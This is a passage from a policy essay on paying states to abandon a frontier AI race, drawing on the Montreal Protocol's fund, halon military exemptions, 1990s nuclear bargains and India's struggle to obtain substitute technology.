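No one knows what the spending will earn, either. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle put $556.9 billion into capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion their businesses generated, according to a Reuters analysis cited in *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October after disappointing results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. A state that stayed out will have avoided a loss if the investment fails, but if it succeeds,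 the gains could be many times the spending and would be shared by the companies and their customers.

### Estimates of the gains

Most published estimates give the gain as an increase in GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects nine of them. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7%, and Aldasoro and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, expect 20 to 45%. All of these assume that AI replaces only part of human labor. For AI that could do every human job, the council cites Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that the economy would grow by 45% *a year*, doubling in less than two years. The council's own analysis does not cover such AI.

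The council says AI investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, since it raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive.

Similar methods can produce very different estimates of AI's effect on productivity. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and labor's share of costs (57%), which gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied similar quantities and got less than a tenth of that. The paper attributes the difference to today's better models and the further gains that larger ones should bring.

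*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation for the spread in estimates. High estimates assume AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work and then improves itself, while low ones cover only recent models such as GPT-4. States in an AI race are competing for self-improving AI, so the low estimates largely leave out what those states hope to gain.

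The high estimates may still be wrong. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which growth explodes and others in which bottlenecks hold it back. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the work of building a power station instantly, but the last tenth took as long as before. Stations would be built ten times faster, but further improvements in AI would speed up construction only if they shortened that last tenth.

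The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI by 2030 outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, their median forecast had the American economy growing 3.5% a year and reaching $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than they otherwise expected. AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% by 2050 in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

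Even within a single scenario, the economists' 80% range for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. An economy growing at 1% a year for 25 years becomes 28% larger, while one growing at 7% becomes more than five times as large. Knowing exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would therefore not be enough to calculate what a loser had forgone.

### A fixed sum or a percentage

The parties could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on a percentage of the gains. In the earlier example of a trailing state with a 10% chance of winning, the leader stood to gain 900 and the state needed 71 to stop, about 8% of the gain. If the leader stood to gain 9,000, the state would need 800, which is eleven times as much but still only about 9% of the gain.

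A percentage also keeps its value if the winner's economy grows rapidly. Suppose a winner with an income of 1,000 today promises either a fixed 50 a year or 5% of its income each year.

| Winner's annual growth | Its income after 25 years | The fixed 50, as a share of that income | A 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,282 | 3.9% | 64 |
| 3.5% | 2,363 | 2.1% | 118 |
| 7% | 5,427 | 0.9% | 271 |

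Research on redistribution supports tying payments to income from physical capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. They therefore favor giving people ownership of that capital, or an income that rises with its earnings. They focus mostly on inequality among people, but the argument extends to a state whose citizens own little of the world's computing power.

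The parties would still have plenty to negotiate in setting the percentage. In the example, the necessary share depends heavily on the state's chance of winning, and doubling that chance to 20% raises the share to 17%. Every state would therefore have reason to exaggerate its chances.

The parties would also have to decide what the percentage applies to. Five percent of the cash that the five American companies generated in the first nine months of 2026 would have been $27 billion, six times everything the Fund has granted. Applied to the cash left after capital spending, the same percentage would have yielded nothing, because the companies spent more than they generated. If AI earns less than expected, a state promised only a percentage will have closed its laboratories for very little. A fixed grant for the listed costs, plus a percentage, would reduce that risk.

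### What would replace frontier AI

The Fund could also replace what a country gave up, because refrigerators can run on other coolants. Pfluger reports that the switch had a relatively small effect on China's growth and exports.

A state without frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) could use narrower systems. A hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need AI that can do a researcher's job. O'Neill and colleagues would prefer such tools to more autonomous AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that many ordinary uses of AI are yet necessary for meeting human rights. One use they say might be necessary is predicting extreme weather, which a specialized system could do. At least for now, narrower AI might replace much of what states that never competed would otherwise miss.

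It would be a poorer substitute for a trailing state that had hoped to win. Chemists could look for a refrigerant that didn't destroy ozone because the cooling effect of CFCs did not depend on ozone destruction. In AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are much harder to separate. A system that can do most research can probably also do AI research, so a substitute that fully matched frontier AI would restart the race.

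Another possible replacement is access to a frontier system that somebody else runs. In the American-led project described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers outside the project could build smaller models or adapt the project's own. Licensed users in participating countries could have the newest chips only after the project had used them to train a model, so they would be working with older chips. This might matter little to a hospital, but if productivity rises with the size of the model, as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* predicts, some users would be less productive because of the delay.

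Access would also not replace the income from owning the system. In the model used by Growiec and colleagues, earnings on foreign-owned AI leave the country, and domestic inequality is the same whether they go to foreigners or to an AI that controls its own wealth. A state with access might become much more productive and still pay a large part of the gain to the owner, so it would probably want a share of the profits too.

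A substitute may also not last. Pfluger notes that India worried about transitional chemicals that would need replacing within several decades. According to UNEP, the rules for hydrofluorocarbons allow companies that had switched to them from CFCs to receive money to switch again. An AI system might be out of date within a year, but the Fund pays running costs only for a transition period.

People who favor compensation can answer that substitutes for CFCs also looked unlikely until the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop them. A ban on frontier training might similarly move money and talent into narrower AI, so the lack of a good substitute today is weak evidence that none will appear. But chemists had a fixed target, because CFC-12 cooled no better in 1990 than it had in 1928. Narrower AI would have to keep up with an advancing frontier unless the leading state stopped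 as well. In that case it would only have to match what everyone else was using, which is much closer to the position of a refrigerator maker under the Montreal Protocol.

### Whether large gains make payment cheap

If AI makes the winner enormously rich, it could compensate the losers generously with a small share of its income. A poorer state may also prefer a certain payment to a small chance of a fortune, and so accept less. In the economists' rapid scenario, the American economy in 2050 is $11 trillion a year larger than they otherwise expect. At the 8% share from the invented example, a trailing state would receive $880 billion a year. That is almost 200 times what the Fund has granted in its history, but only 1.6% of American output in that scenario.

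The same calculation is less encouraging for a near-equal rival, which needed 44% of the gain in the example. That would be $4.8 trillion a year, almost 9% of American output, and Congress would have to keep sending it to the country's main competitor. The gains would also arrive years after the rival had stopped racing, so early payments would have to come from an economy that was not yet much richer.

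## Whether money can offset a loss of security

A payment of $4.8 trillion a year to a near-equal rival would replace only lost income. The rival would still face a winner whose AI might break into its networks or design better weapons, and its government would want to know what sum, if any, could make up for that risk.

The ozone negotiations raised this problem too, although refrigerators have little to do with war. Armed forces used the same chemicals, and for some purposes they had nothing else that worked.

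### Halons and CFCs in weapons

In 1987 every weapon in the world depended on ozone-depleting substances for its manufacture, use or servicing, according to Andersen, Morehouse and colleagues (2023) in *Military Leadership Spun Off to Civilian Sectors Protects Global Security*. Halons were especially hard to replace. A shell that penetrates a tank can vaporize the tank's fuel, and a halon system discharges within a few tens of milliseconds to stop the vapor from exploding around the crew. Military aircraft carried halons to fight engine fires, and the systems protecting a large warship's machinery could hold several tonnes, according to UNEP's *2006 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (2007).

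CFC-113 was a solvent for cleaning electronics and precision parts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991) that the US Air Force used large quantities of it and another solvent, methyl chloroform, to make the guidance systems of two nuclear missiles. GAO also found that the Pentagon had bought more than 28 million pounds of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 1990.

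The military services disagreed about how much halon they needed. They used the same definition of a "mission critical" use, but the Navy put 91% of its 1989 halon purchases in that category and the Army only 1%. An Army official told GAO that a broader reading would have made it harder to push units to adopt alternatives. Some of the uses the Navy called critical may therefore have been merely convenient, and anyone who paid states for lost security would have to deal with similar claims.

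### How armed forces kept their supplies

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and import of ozone-depleting chemicals but not their use, so a navy could keep refilling its halon extinguishers from a stockpile after the factories had closed.

The United States built up reserves of ozone-depleting chemicals for this purpose. The U.S. Department of Defense (2016) reported that American forces had turned in about 10 million pounds of them for reuse, and acknowledged that replacing them had proved harder than it projected. Every Army unit's request for the most damaging of these chemicals needs approval from a single office, according to the U.S. Army's *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (2020). Britain has a similar bank. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ozone Depleting Substances and Fluorinated Greenhouse Gases Policy* (2026) requires units to offer the bank the gases they recover from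 old equipment, and allows them to use military exemptions only when they cannot practicably get the capability they need any other way.

A state without enough stock could ask the other parties for permission to make more. In 1992 the parties agreed to allow this for "essential" uses if existing stocks were inadequate and no acceptable alternative was available, according to UNEP's record of the meeting. UNEP's *Decision X/6* allowed Poland 1.7 tonnes of CFC-113 for maintaining torpedoes, and the parties allowed the United States methyl chloroform for making solid rocket motors. Russia received exemptions for its aerospace industry for years, including 75 tonnes of CFC-113 in 2015 under UNEP's *Decision XXVI/3*. DeSombre reports that the parties refused a number of applications.

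Title 42 of the United States Code also allows the president to order the production and use of halons and one CFC when national security requires it and no adequate substitute exists, but only as far as the Protocol permits.

Developing countries' armed forces received help too. As part of its work under the Fund, UNEP prepared a guide for them, *Maintaining military readiness by managing ozone depleting substances* (2000). A published summary describes the use of these chemicals as "directly linked to military readiness and national security". The Fund therefore dealt with a security stake, but it did so by helping armies manage their supplies and change equipment, not by paying them to become weaker.

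These supplies will eventually run out. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that halon 1301, the main halon in fixed systems, will run out in about 2035, give or take four years. The British government's list, *Critical uses of halons*, gives 2040 as the deadline for removing it from military submarines. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency took steps to stop companies from destroying usable halon 1301, which it called critical for aviation, defense and energy (EPA, 2025).

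### Why nobody gained a military edge

UNEP found that by 2006 no new design of military equipment needed halons. Older equipment was harder to convert because the alternatives could be heavier, bulkier or more toxic. Australia and Germany had trouble converting the main machinery spaces of their warships, and UNEP expected some halon systems to stay in service until the middle of the century.

Andersen and colleagues give a more positive account, in which military systems performed as well as before or better and costs often fell. Andersen and Morehouse both worked on the phase-out and praise what armed forces achieved, so UNEP's list of difficulties helps balance their account. But even those difficulties did not disarm any force, since each could keep its halon wherever nothing else worked.

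India came closest to an exception. Some of its Russian-made aircraft, vehicles and ships used halon 2402. Most of the stocks were in Russia and Ukraine, which had both banned exports, and UNEP's experts reported growing concern about whether India could keep servicing this equipment. India could therefore have lost some military strength relative to other states, but because of limited access to foreign stocks, not because it had cut its own use faster than its rivals.

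Having more halon than the enemy is also of little use, because a tank needs only enough to put out its own fires. Armed forces therefore had little reason to hide substitutes from one another. Between 1991 and 2009 they held seven international workshops to compare alternatives and policies, and military organizations from NATO, former communist countries and the developing world contributed to UNEP's guide.

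When China gave up a tonne of CFCs, every other country, including its potential enemies, was slightly better protected from ultraviolet light, and China was no easier to attack. If China gave up its most advanced AI, the danger of an accident might fall for everyone, but the United States would also become stronger relative to China.

### Adding security to the two-country example

In the earlier example, the poor country needed at least 5 to give up CFCs and the rich country would pay up to 100. If giving up a technology also reduces the poor country's security, and it values that loss at *s*, it needs at least 5 + *s*.

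| Security loss, *s* | Least the poor country would accept | Most the rich country would pay | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | Yes |
| 50 | 55 | 100 | Yes |
| 95 | 100 | 100 | Only just |
| 120 | 125 | 100 | No |

In the last row, any sum the rich country would offer leaves the poor country worse off than if it had refused, so refusing is not greedy.

The table assumes that the rich country gains nothing from the poor one's weakness. A rival would gain something, and would pay for it. If it values this gain at *t*, it will pay up to 100 + *t*, and a deal is possible when

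*s* − *t* ≤ 95.

If one state values the security it gains exactly as much as the other values what it loses, *s* and *t* cancel out and a deal is as easy as before, so a shift in power does not by itself make payment impossible.

But *s* and *t* will often differ. A government that fears conquest probably cares more about avoiding it than its rival cares about an extra margin of safety. Suppose *s* is 120 and *t* is 40. The poor country needs 125 and the rich one will pay up to 140, so they can still agree. If *s* is 150 instead, they can't agree.

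The rich country may also worry about what its rival will buy with the money. Donors to the Fund could pay for refrigerator factories without much fear of this, but cash given to a rival may end up paying for missiles. Suppose each 1 that the rich country pays also reduces its security by an amount it values at 0.5. It would then pay at most 93 for a deal it values at 140, well below the 125 that the poor country needs.

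A government might also refuse to accept a serious risk of conquest at any price, in which case *s* is effectively infinite.

International relations scholars have debated for decades how often states reason this way. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states will turn down an agreement that benefits them if it benefits a rival more, because a partner may later become an enemy. Robert Powell replied in 1991 that this depends on whether the rival could use its larger gain to attack. Where war is too destructive to be a realistic option, states can care only about their own gains. By Powell's reasoning, the ozone treaty was easy in this respect because no state could use its gains from the treaty to fight a war, and an agreement on AI would be harder the more useful AI turns out to be in war.

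### States that took payment for weapons

Three bargains in the 1990s are evidence against the view that governments won't trade security for money. In each, a government accepted payment for giving up weapons, the material in them or the means of making them.

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, the world's third-largest arsenal. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send them all to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, starting with 100 tonnes, and the United States advanced Russia $60 million to help pay for the fuel. Russia also wrote off some of Ukraine's debts for oil and gas, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling, a sum it later increased.

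Ukraine asked for binding security guarantees as well as money, but the United States was unwilling to give guarantees that could have obliged it to fight. Ukraine settled for the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it.

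The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

The 1994 bargain shows that at least one state will take payment for giving up nuclear weapons. It is less clear that Ukraine sold its security, because it had the warheads but could not use them without launch codes that Russia controlled. Ukraine might have gained control in time, but it would then have had to maintain the weapons at great expense while the West and Russia isolated it. It therefore gave up only the chance of a deterrent. Other governments have certainly noticed that many Ukrainians now think that chance was worth far more than they got for it.

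Russia's own sale went much better. Under a February 1993 agreement, it diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, enough for about 20,000 weapons, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Russia earned about $17 billion over twenty years, and for much of that time the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity. The agreement included no promises of protection, but each side's inspectors could check that the other was handling the uranium as promised. The deal survived disputes over price and the wars in Kosovo and Georgia, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013.

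But this uranium was surplus, from warheads Russia was already dismantling. Russia kept thousands of others, more than enough to deter an attack, so *s* in the formula was close to zero. The sale shows that rivals can trade in weapons material for decades, but it provides very little evidence about whether Russia would have sold the warheads it relied on.

North Korea is a closer match for a state asked to abandon a programme before it succeeds. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium-producing reactor, stopped building two larger ones and closed the plant that could extract plutonium from their fuel. It was to dismantle them all later. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, to be built by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of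 heavy fuel oil a year.

The agreement described the oil as offsetting the energy North Korea gave up by freezing its reactors. This is very close to an incremental cost under the Fund's rules, with electricity as the baseline. But nobody thought North Korea wanted plutonium mainly for electricity. To make up for the lost security, the agreement offered better relations and a formal assurance that the United States would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

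The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors on site. The oil often came late, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. North Korea had also been pursuing a bomb through enriched uranium. When the United States confronted it in October 2002, the deal collapsed within months. The oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

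The case suggests that energy and money could delay one programme for a long time but did not satisfy the government's wish for a deterrent. The delay was still valuable because the frozen reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of weapons. Similarly, a deal that delayed a dangerous AI project by eight years might be worth paying for even if it then failed.

The three cases are evidence against the claim that security can never be bought, but they are only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to buy it. Russia sold what it didn't need, and Ukraine sold what it couldn't yet use. North Korea, which had the strongest reason to want a weapon, took the payment and kept the option of building one.

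### Governments treat frontier AI as a security asset

An AI race would raise the same difficulty only if governments thought AI mattered for their defense, and the leading ones plainly do. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI made it American policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance", partly for national security. In July his administration published *Winning the Race*, a plan whose introduction describes technological dominance as "a national security imperative".

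The Pentagon has acted on this view. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their most advanced systems. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute in February 2025 and gave more attention to weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

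China's government publishes less about its military plans, but some of its actions suggest that it treats AI expertise as a security matter, which governments do not usually do with refrigeration technology. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information.

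American export controls on advanced chips also treat computing power as a security matter, and the November 2026 limits on remote access extend the same policy. Yet the United States has been willing to accept money for part of this advantage. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

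Like Russia's uranium sale, these arrangements are better evidence that a state will sell its surplus than that it will sell its lead over its rivals. They look a lot like selling security for cash, as critics in Congress said, but the administration kept Nvidia's newest chips out of the deal. It also argued that Chinese dependence on American chips would serve American interests, so it may not have thought it was giving up any security.

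### Which losers have a security stake

All three kinds of loser could be less safe if somebody else has far more powerful AI. But a payment for stopping has to cover only the security that a state loses *by stopping*, and some states would lose much less than others.

States that never competed lose no security by accepting payment, because they had no chance of winning anyway. They may well fear the winner, or criminals who use its AI systems, and aid could help them protect their power grids and hospitals. A neighbor of the winner may also want promises of protection. But these fears do not make a deal harder to reach, and a fund could treat these states much as the Multilateral Fund treats countries with little industry to convert.

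The security a racing state gives up by stopping depends on its chance of winning. In the earlier example, a trailing state had a 10% chance and a near-equal rival a 50% chance. Suppose losing the race would reduce either state's security by an amount worth 300. Leaving accidents aside, the trailing state gives up only a tenth of that by stopping, or 30, because it would probably have lost anyway. The near-equal rival gives up half, or 150.

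| State asked to stop | Least it would accept, for income alone | Least it would accept, with security | Most the leader would pay | Most it would pay if each 1 costs it another 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing state | 71 | 101 | 181 | 121 |
| Near-equal rival | 395 | 545 | 505 | 337 |

The leader can pay the trailing state enough to stop, even if it worries about how that state will spend the money. The near-equal rival needs 40 more than the leader would pay. The leader might pay the extra 40 to be safe from that rival, but if it fears that the money will fund weapons, the most it would pay falls to 337, which is less than the rival's lost income alone.

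These numbers are invented, and some trailing states have far more at stake than a 10% chance suggests. A small state with a hostile neighbor might see its own AI as its best hope of catching up militarily, as North Korea saw plutonium. An ally of the leader has much less to lose by dropping out because it already relies on the leader for its defense. Britain, for example, would lose less security than China by leaving the race to the United States, whatever their chances of winning.

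Nuclear weapons may also reduce the stake. A rival that can destroy the winner's cities is still hard to conquer after it loses an AI race, just as Russia was still safe from invasion after it sold its uranium. These weapons would not protect the rival if AI could locate its missiles or disable their controls, and nobody knows whether it could. A government that fears this possibility will want to stay in the race, and a larger payment would do little to reassure it.

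A leader can do more to reduce the rival's security loss by stopping as well. If both states stop at the same level, neither gains an edge, *s* is close to zero, and any payment only has to cover lost income. Armed forces were in roughly this position under the Montreal Protocol, where the same limits on new halon eventually applied to everyone. The rival would still need a way to know that the leader had stopped.

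## Whether money can offset dependence and lost sovereignty

A state that felt safe from attack might still refuse to rely on another country for something its economy needs. If it closed its AI laboratories in return for money, it would probably have to get its most capable AI from foreign companies, which could raise the price or end the service. It would then be less able to run its own affairs without others' permission or supplies. India had the same worry in the ozone talks, but about refrigerants and fire extinguishers, whereas AI might end up in every industry.

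### What India feared

Indian officials blamed rich countries for the problem and saw pressure from them as a threat to India's sovereignty. Indian critics used the phrase "green imperialism", which Pfluger explains as forcing environmental views on others for economic or political gain. Western companies could gain because they would be selling the substitutes.

India had only just stopped depending on foreign CFCs. Its firms acquired the technology in the late 1980s for $1.5 million and were still recovering the cost a decade later, according to Jayashree Watal's case study in a collection edited by Jha and Hoffmann, *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. A draft UNEP study of the costs called developing economies "especially vulnerable to sudden externally imposed changes" in the availability of a technology.

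Asthma inhalers show what Indians could lose. Watal found that the new CFC-free inhalers imported by multinational companies cost 10 to 15 times as much as the CFC inhalers made by an Indian-owned firm. Patients avoided the higher price only as long as the local firm could keep using CFCs.

### The promise in Article 10A

India doubted that rich countries would share their technology and wanted the treaty to make sharing "mandatory", according to an opinion article in The Hindu. Early in the 1990 talks, negotiators had a single draft article covering both technology and money, as the agenda in UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* shows. The final text splits them into two articles. Article 10 created the Fund, with a committee to run it and a scale for dividing the cost, while Article 10A, on technology, has no comparable arrangements.

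Article 10A requires each party to take "every practicable step" to get the best available substitutes and related technologies to developing countries quickly, "under fair and most favourable conditions". This obliges governments to try, but it doesn't oblige the companies that owned most of the technology to sell a licence, accept a particular price or meet a deadline. The steps must also be consistent with the programmes the Fund supports, so a government could arguably do little about a technology the Fund would not pay for.

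Governments understood at the time that the amendment did not require developed countries to transfer technology. Three days after the London meeting, the British government told the House of Commons that it could not guarantee transfers because governments "do not own the technology" (Hansard). In August a member of India's upper house asked whether developed countries had agreed to share their knowledge. Maneka Gandhi, minister of state in the environment ministry, replied that the parties would take every practicable step (Rajya Sabha 1990). Her answer was accurate but promised much less than a mandatory transfer. Pfluger's account overstates the text by saying that the amendment required one.

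If the technology did not arrive, the treaty temporarily protected India from non-compliance proceedings, but it put no pressure on the company that had refused to sell.

### India tries to buy HFC-134a

HFC-134a was the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. According to *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015), Du Pont and the British company ICI opened the first commercial plants in 1990. India's CFC makers also wanted to produce HFC-134a, because otherwise they would have nothing of their own to sell through the distribution network they had built at home and abroad.

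Watal reports that a foreign producer quoted one Indian company $25 million for the technology. As alternatives, the producer offered a joint venture in which it would hold the majority or a licence that restricted exports from India. The Indian company rejected all three offers.

Indian producers thought the technology was worth at most $8 million, assuming that HFC-134a sold for $4.50 a kilogram. By 1997 HFC-134a had fallen to $3, and they cut their estimate to $2 million. Both estimates come from the buyers, who had reason to call the quoted fee too high. An outside study for the World Bank had estimated the fee at $10 million to $25 million, so the quote was at the top of that range.

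Both sides may have acted sensibly. Indian industry sources told Watal that the suppliers feared a new competitor in India and abroad. If selling the technology would cost its owner $25 million in lost profits and it is worth $8 million to the buyer, they cannot agree on a price unless somebody else contributes at least $17 million. India proposed a similar arrangement. It asked the parties to oblige owners to transfer their technology on fair terms and to let the Fund compensate the owners.

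The Fund could have afforded the quoted price, which was less than a third of the $82 million that India later received for closing its CFC production. Patents and royalties were on the Executive Committee's list of eligible costs, but the Committee had not yet written rules for financing new plants to make substitutes. In 1993–94 two Indian producers commissioned an Indian government institute to develop its own process. According to Watal, the donors would pay for such research only if India promised never to ask for money to buy technology in the same sector. India thought this was too much to give up, so the companies and the government paid for the work themselves.

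The $82 million did not solve the problem either. The committee based it on lost profits and the cost of switching the plants to other products, and the agreement ruled out further money for making alternatives, according to Seidel and colleagues. China did better because one of its companies already held its own patents for HFC-134a. The government gave that company $17 million of China's grant to build a plant that could make 5,000 tonnes a year.

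India had similar trouble with HFC-227ea, a replacement for the halon in fixed fire-suppression systems. The owners of the technology wanted a majority share in any Indian venture, and without a deal India's power stations and armed forces would have to import the chemical. Watal's industry sources said that Chinese and Russian companies had worked out how to make it, but that an American company's patent would stop them from selling it.

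### How much the dependence mattered

Apart from these two disputes, a 2007 review of the Fund's projects found no cases in which patents had been an obstacle, according to a paper posted by IGSD, an environmental institute. The paper, which shares two authors with the HFC-134a study, found few projects in which the Fund had openly paid for a licence. In one, the Fund approved $238,000 for an Indian rubber company to use another Indian firm's process. Patent owners had not filed in many developing countries, and they often included the cost of a patent in the price of the equipment.

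The paper adds that many patents on making HFC-134a expired before developing countries had to make large cuts, but Watal expected most of them to outlast the 2010 deadline. Both accounts could be right about different patents. A patent usually runs for 20 years from filing, so one filed in 1985 would have expired in 2005 and one filed in 1992 in 2012. Seidel and his co-authors were making recommendations for a new agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, so they had some reason to present patents as manageable.

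The worst fears did not come true. Several more producers had opened HFC-134a plants by 1994, so buyers had a choice of suppliers. By 2015 the chemical cost about twice what CFCs had cost in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation, far less than the three to eight times that companies and officials had predicted. By then an Indian company had learned to make it, and developing countries produced half the world's supply.

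India remained suspicious for longer. In 1995 its environment minister, Kamal Nath, tried to rally developing countries against a proposed change to the treaty. Down To Earth's *Protocol prattles* (1995) reports the complaint that the change would give rich countries a monopoly on exports to developing countries with no CFC industry.

### Why votes made the money easier to accept

Aid donors usually decide how much to give, can attach conditions, and may stop when their priorities change. The Fund's donors instead paid assessed shares, and they could not add a condition that most recipients' representatives opposed, because a committee vote needed a majority of both donors' and recipients' representatives. Pfluger argues that this kept the money from becoming a form of financial control.

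The developing countries' votes mattered in India, where members of parliament were asking whether the treaty still discriminated against such countries (Lok Sabha, 1990, records one such question). A government accused of taking foreign money in exchange for obedience could point to those votes.

But the same rule let donors block any spending they disliked, so equal voting could not make the Fund pay for Indian research. It also did not guarantee generous grants. Another study in Jha and Hoffmann's collection reports that Indian industry put the cost of converting refrigerator compressors at $107 per kilogram of CFCs eliminated. The World Bank suggested $36, and the committee cut this to $14.

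Cash was enough wherever a firm could buy what it needed on an open market. Makers of aerosol sprays, for example, could buy a substitute propellant from a state-owned Indian company for between a third and a half of the price of CFCs. Chemical producers needed more than cash, because the owners of the technology preferred to keep it to themselves. India had joined for money, a share of the votes and a promise of technology. It stayed after little technology had come, which suggests that it could tolerate the remaining dependence, although leaving would also have exposed it to trade restrictions.

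### Money, access and the ability to build

A state that leaves an AI race could receive money, access to a model that someone else runs, a copy of a finished model to run on its own chips (but not the means to train a better one), or the ability to build and run its own. These options leave the supplier with different amounts of power.

| What the state receives | What the supplier can do later |
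|---|---|
| Money | Stop future payments |
| Use of a model on the supplier's computers | Restrict or end the service at once |
| A copy of a model, run on the state's own chips | Withhold newer models and replacement chips |
| The people, methods and chips to train models | Withhold newer chips |

Remote access to AI creates more dependence than money does. Suppose a state receives either 20 a year in cash or AI services of the same value. If the cash stops, it loses 20. If the services stop after its banks and hospitals have come to rely on them, it loses the 20 and perhaps another 50 in disruption. The state would then be better off agreeing to political concessions that it values at up to 70 than losing the services, and the supplier could demand them. Better services would give the supplier more leverage, because the state would have more to lose.

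Extra money could offset an ordinary risk of interruption. If the state expects a 10% chance each year of losing 70, a yearly payment of 7 covers the average loss. But the supplier decides whether to cut off the service, and it may be more willing to do so once the state has closed its own laboratories, so the state can't know the chance of a cutoff when it agrees on the price.

### Suppliers have already cut access

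In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It relented in July. In September Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners from China and other countries where it does not sell its models, wherever the companies were based. The same month Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the press reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The American limits on remote access to advanced chips followed in November.

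Each decision had a security or human rights reason, and most were aimed at a rival or an army. But a US rule published in January 2025 would also have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, including countries on good terms with the United States, such as India and some members of NATO. Only 18 close partners were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

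In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. India had imposed none. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A company that uses an AI model through the same kind of cloud service could lose access in the same way.

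China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip is the best evidence that dependence matters to governments. After the United States allowed sales again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The authorities said they were worried about hidden controls in the hardware, which Nvidia denied installing, and they also wanted customers for Chinese chips. Whichever motive mattered more, China gave up useful computing power it could have bought.

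### When the treaty restrains the technology itself

India tried to escape dependence by asking for technology. The Montreal Protocol could support this because it treated the technology for CFCs differently from the technology for their substitutes. Under Article 4, parties discouraged exports of CFC equipment and know-how to countries outside the treaty, while Article 10A encouraged them to spread the know-how for substitutes. An Indian factory making the substitute HFC-134a did not threaten the ozone layer, so more such factories made the treaty work better.

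An agreement to stop an AI race limits the ability to train the most capable models, so the parties could not offer that ability as compensation. They could still help a state build narrower systems or train its people to test models for safety, but a government that fears dependence on foreign frontier AI would not see this as an adequate replacement.

India is again trying to develop its own technology. In 2025 its government chose a local company, Sarvam AI, to train a large language model in India, much as the two chemical companies had turned to an Indian institute. The ozone treaty didn't prevent the earlier project, but an AI treaty might forbid the new one, depending on how large a training run it permitted.

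Giving the recipient state a copy of a finished model would be a compromise. The recipient could keep running it if relations with the supplier broke down, as armed forces kept halon in stock. But a model may be out of date within a year, whereas halon works just as well after twenty years in a cylinder. The supplier would also be unable to see how the recipient used the model, or to stop the recipient's engineers from removing the safeguards and using it for AI research. A leading state would need that control to enforce the agreement, but the recipient fears being subject to it.

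### Shared control or guaranteed supply

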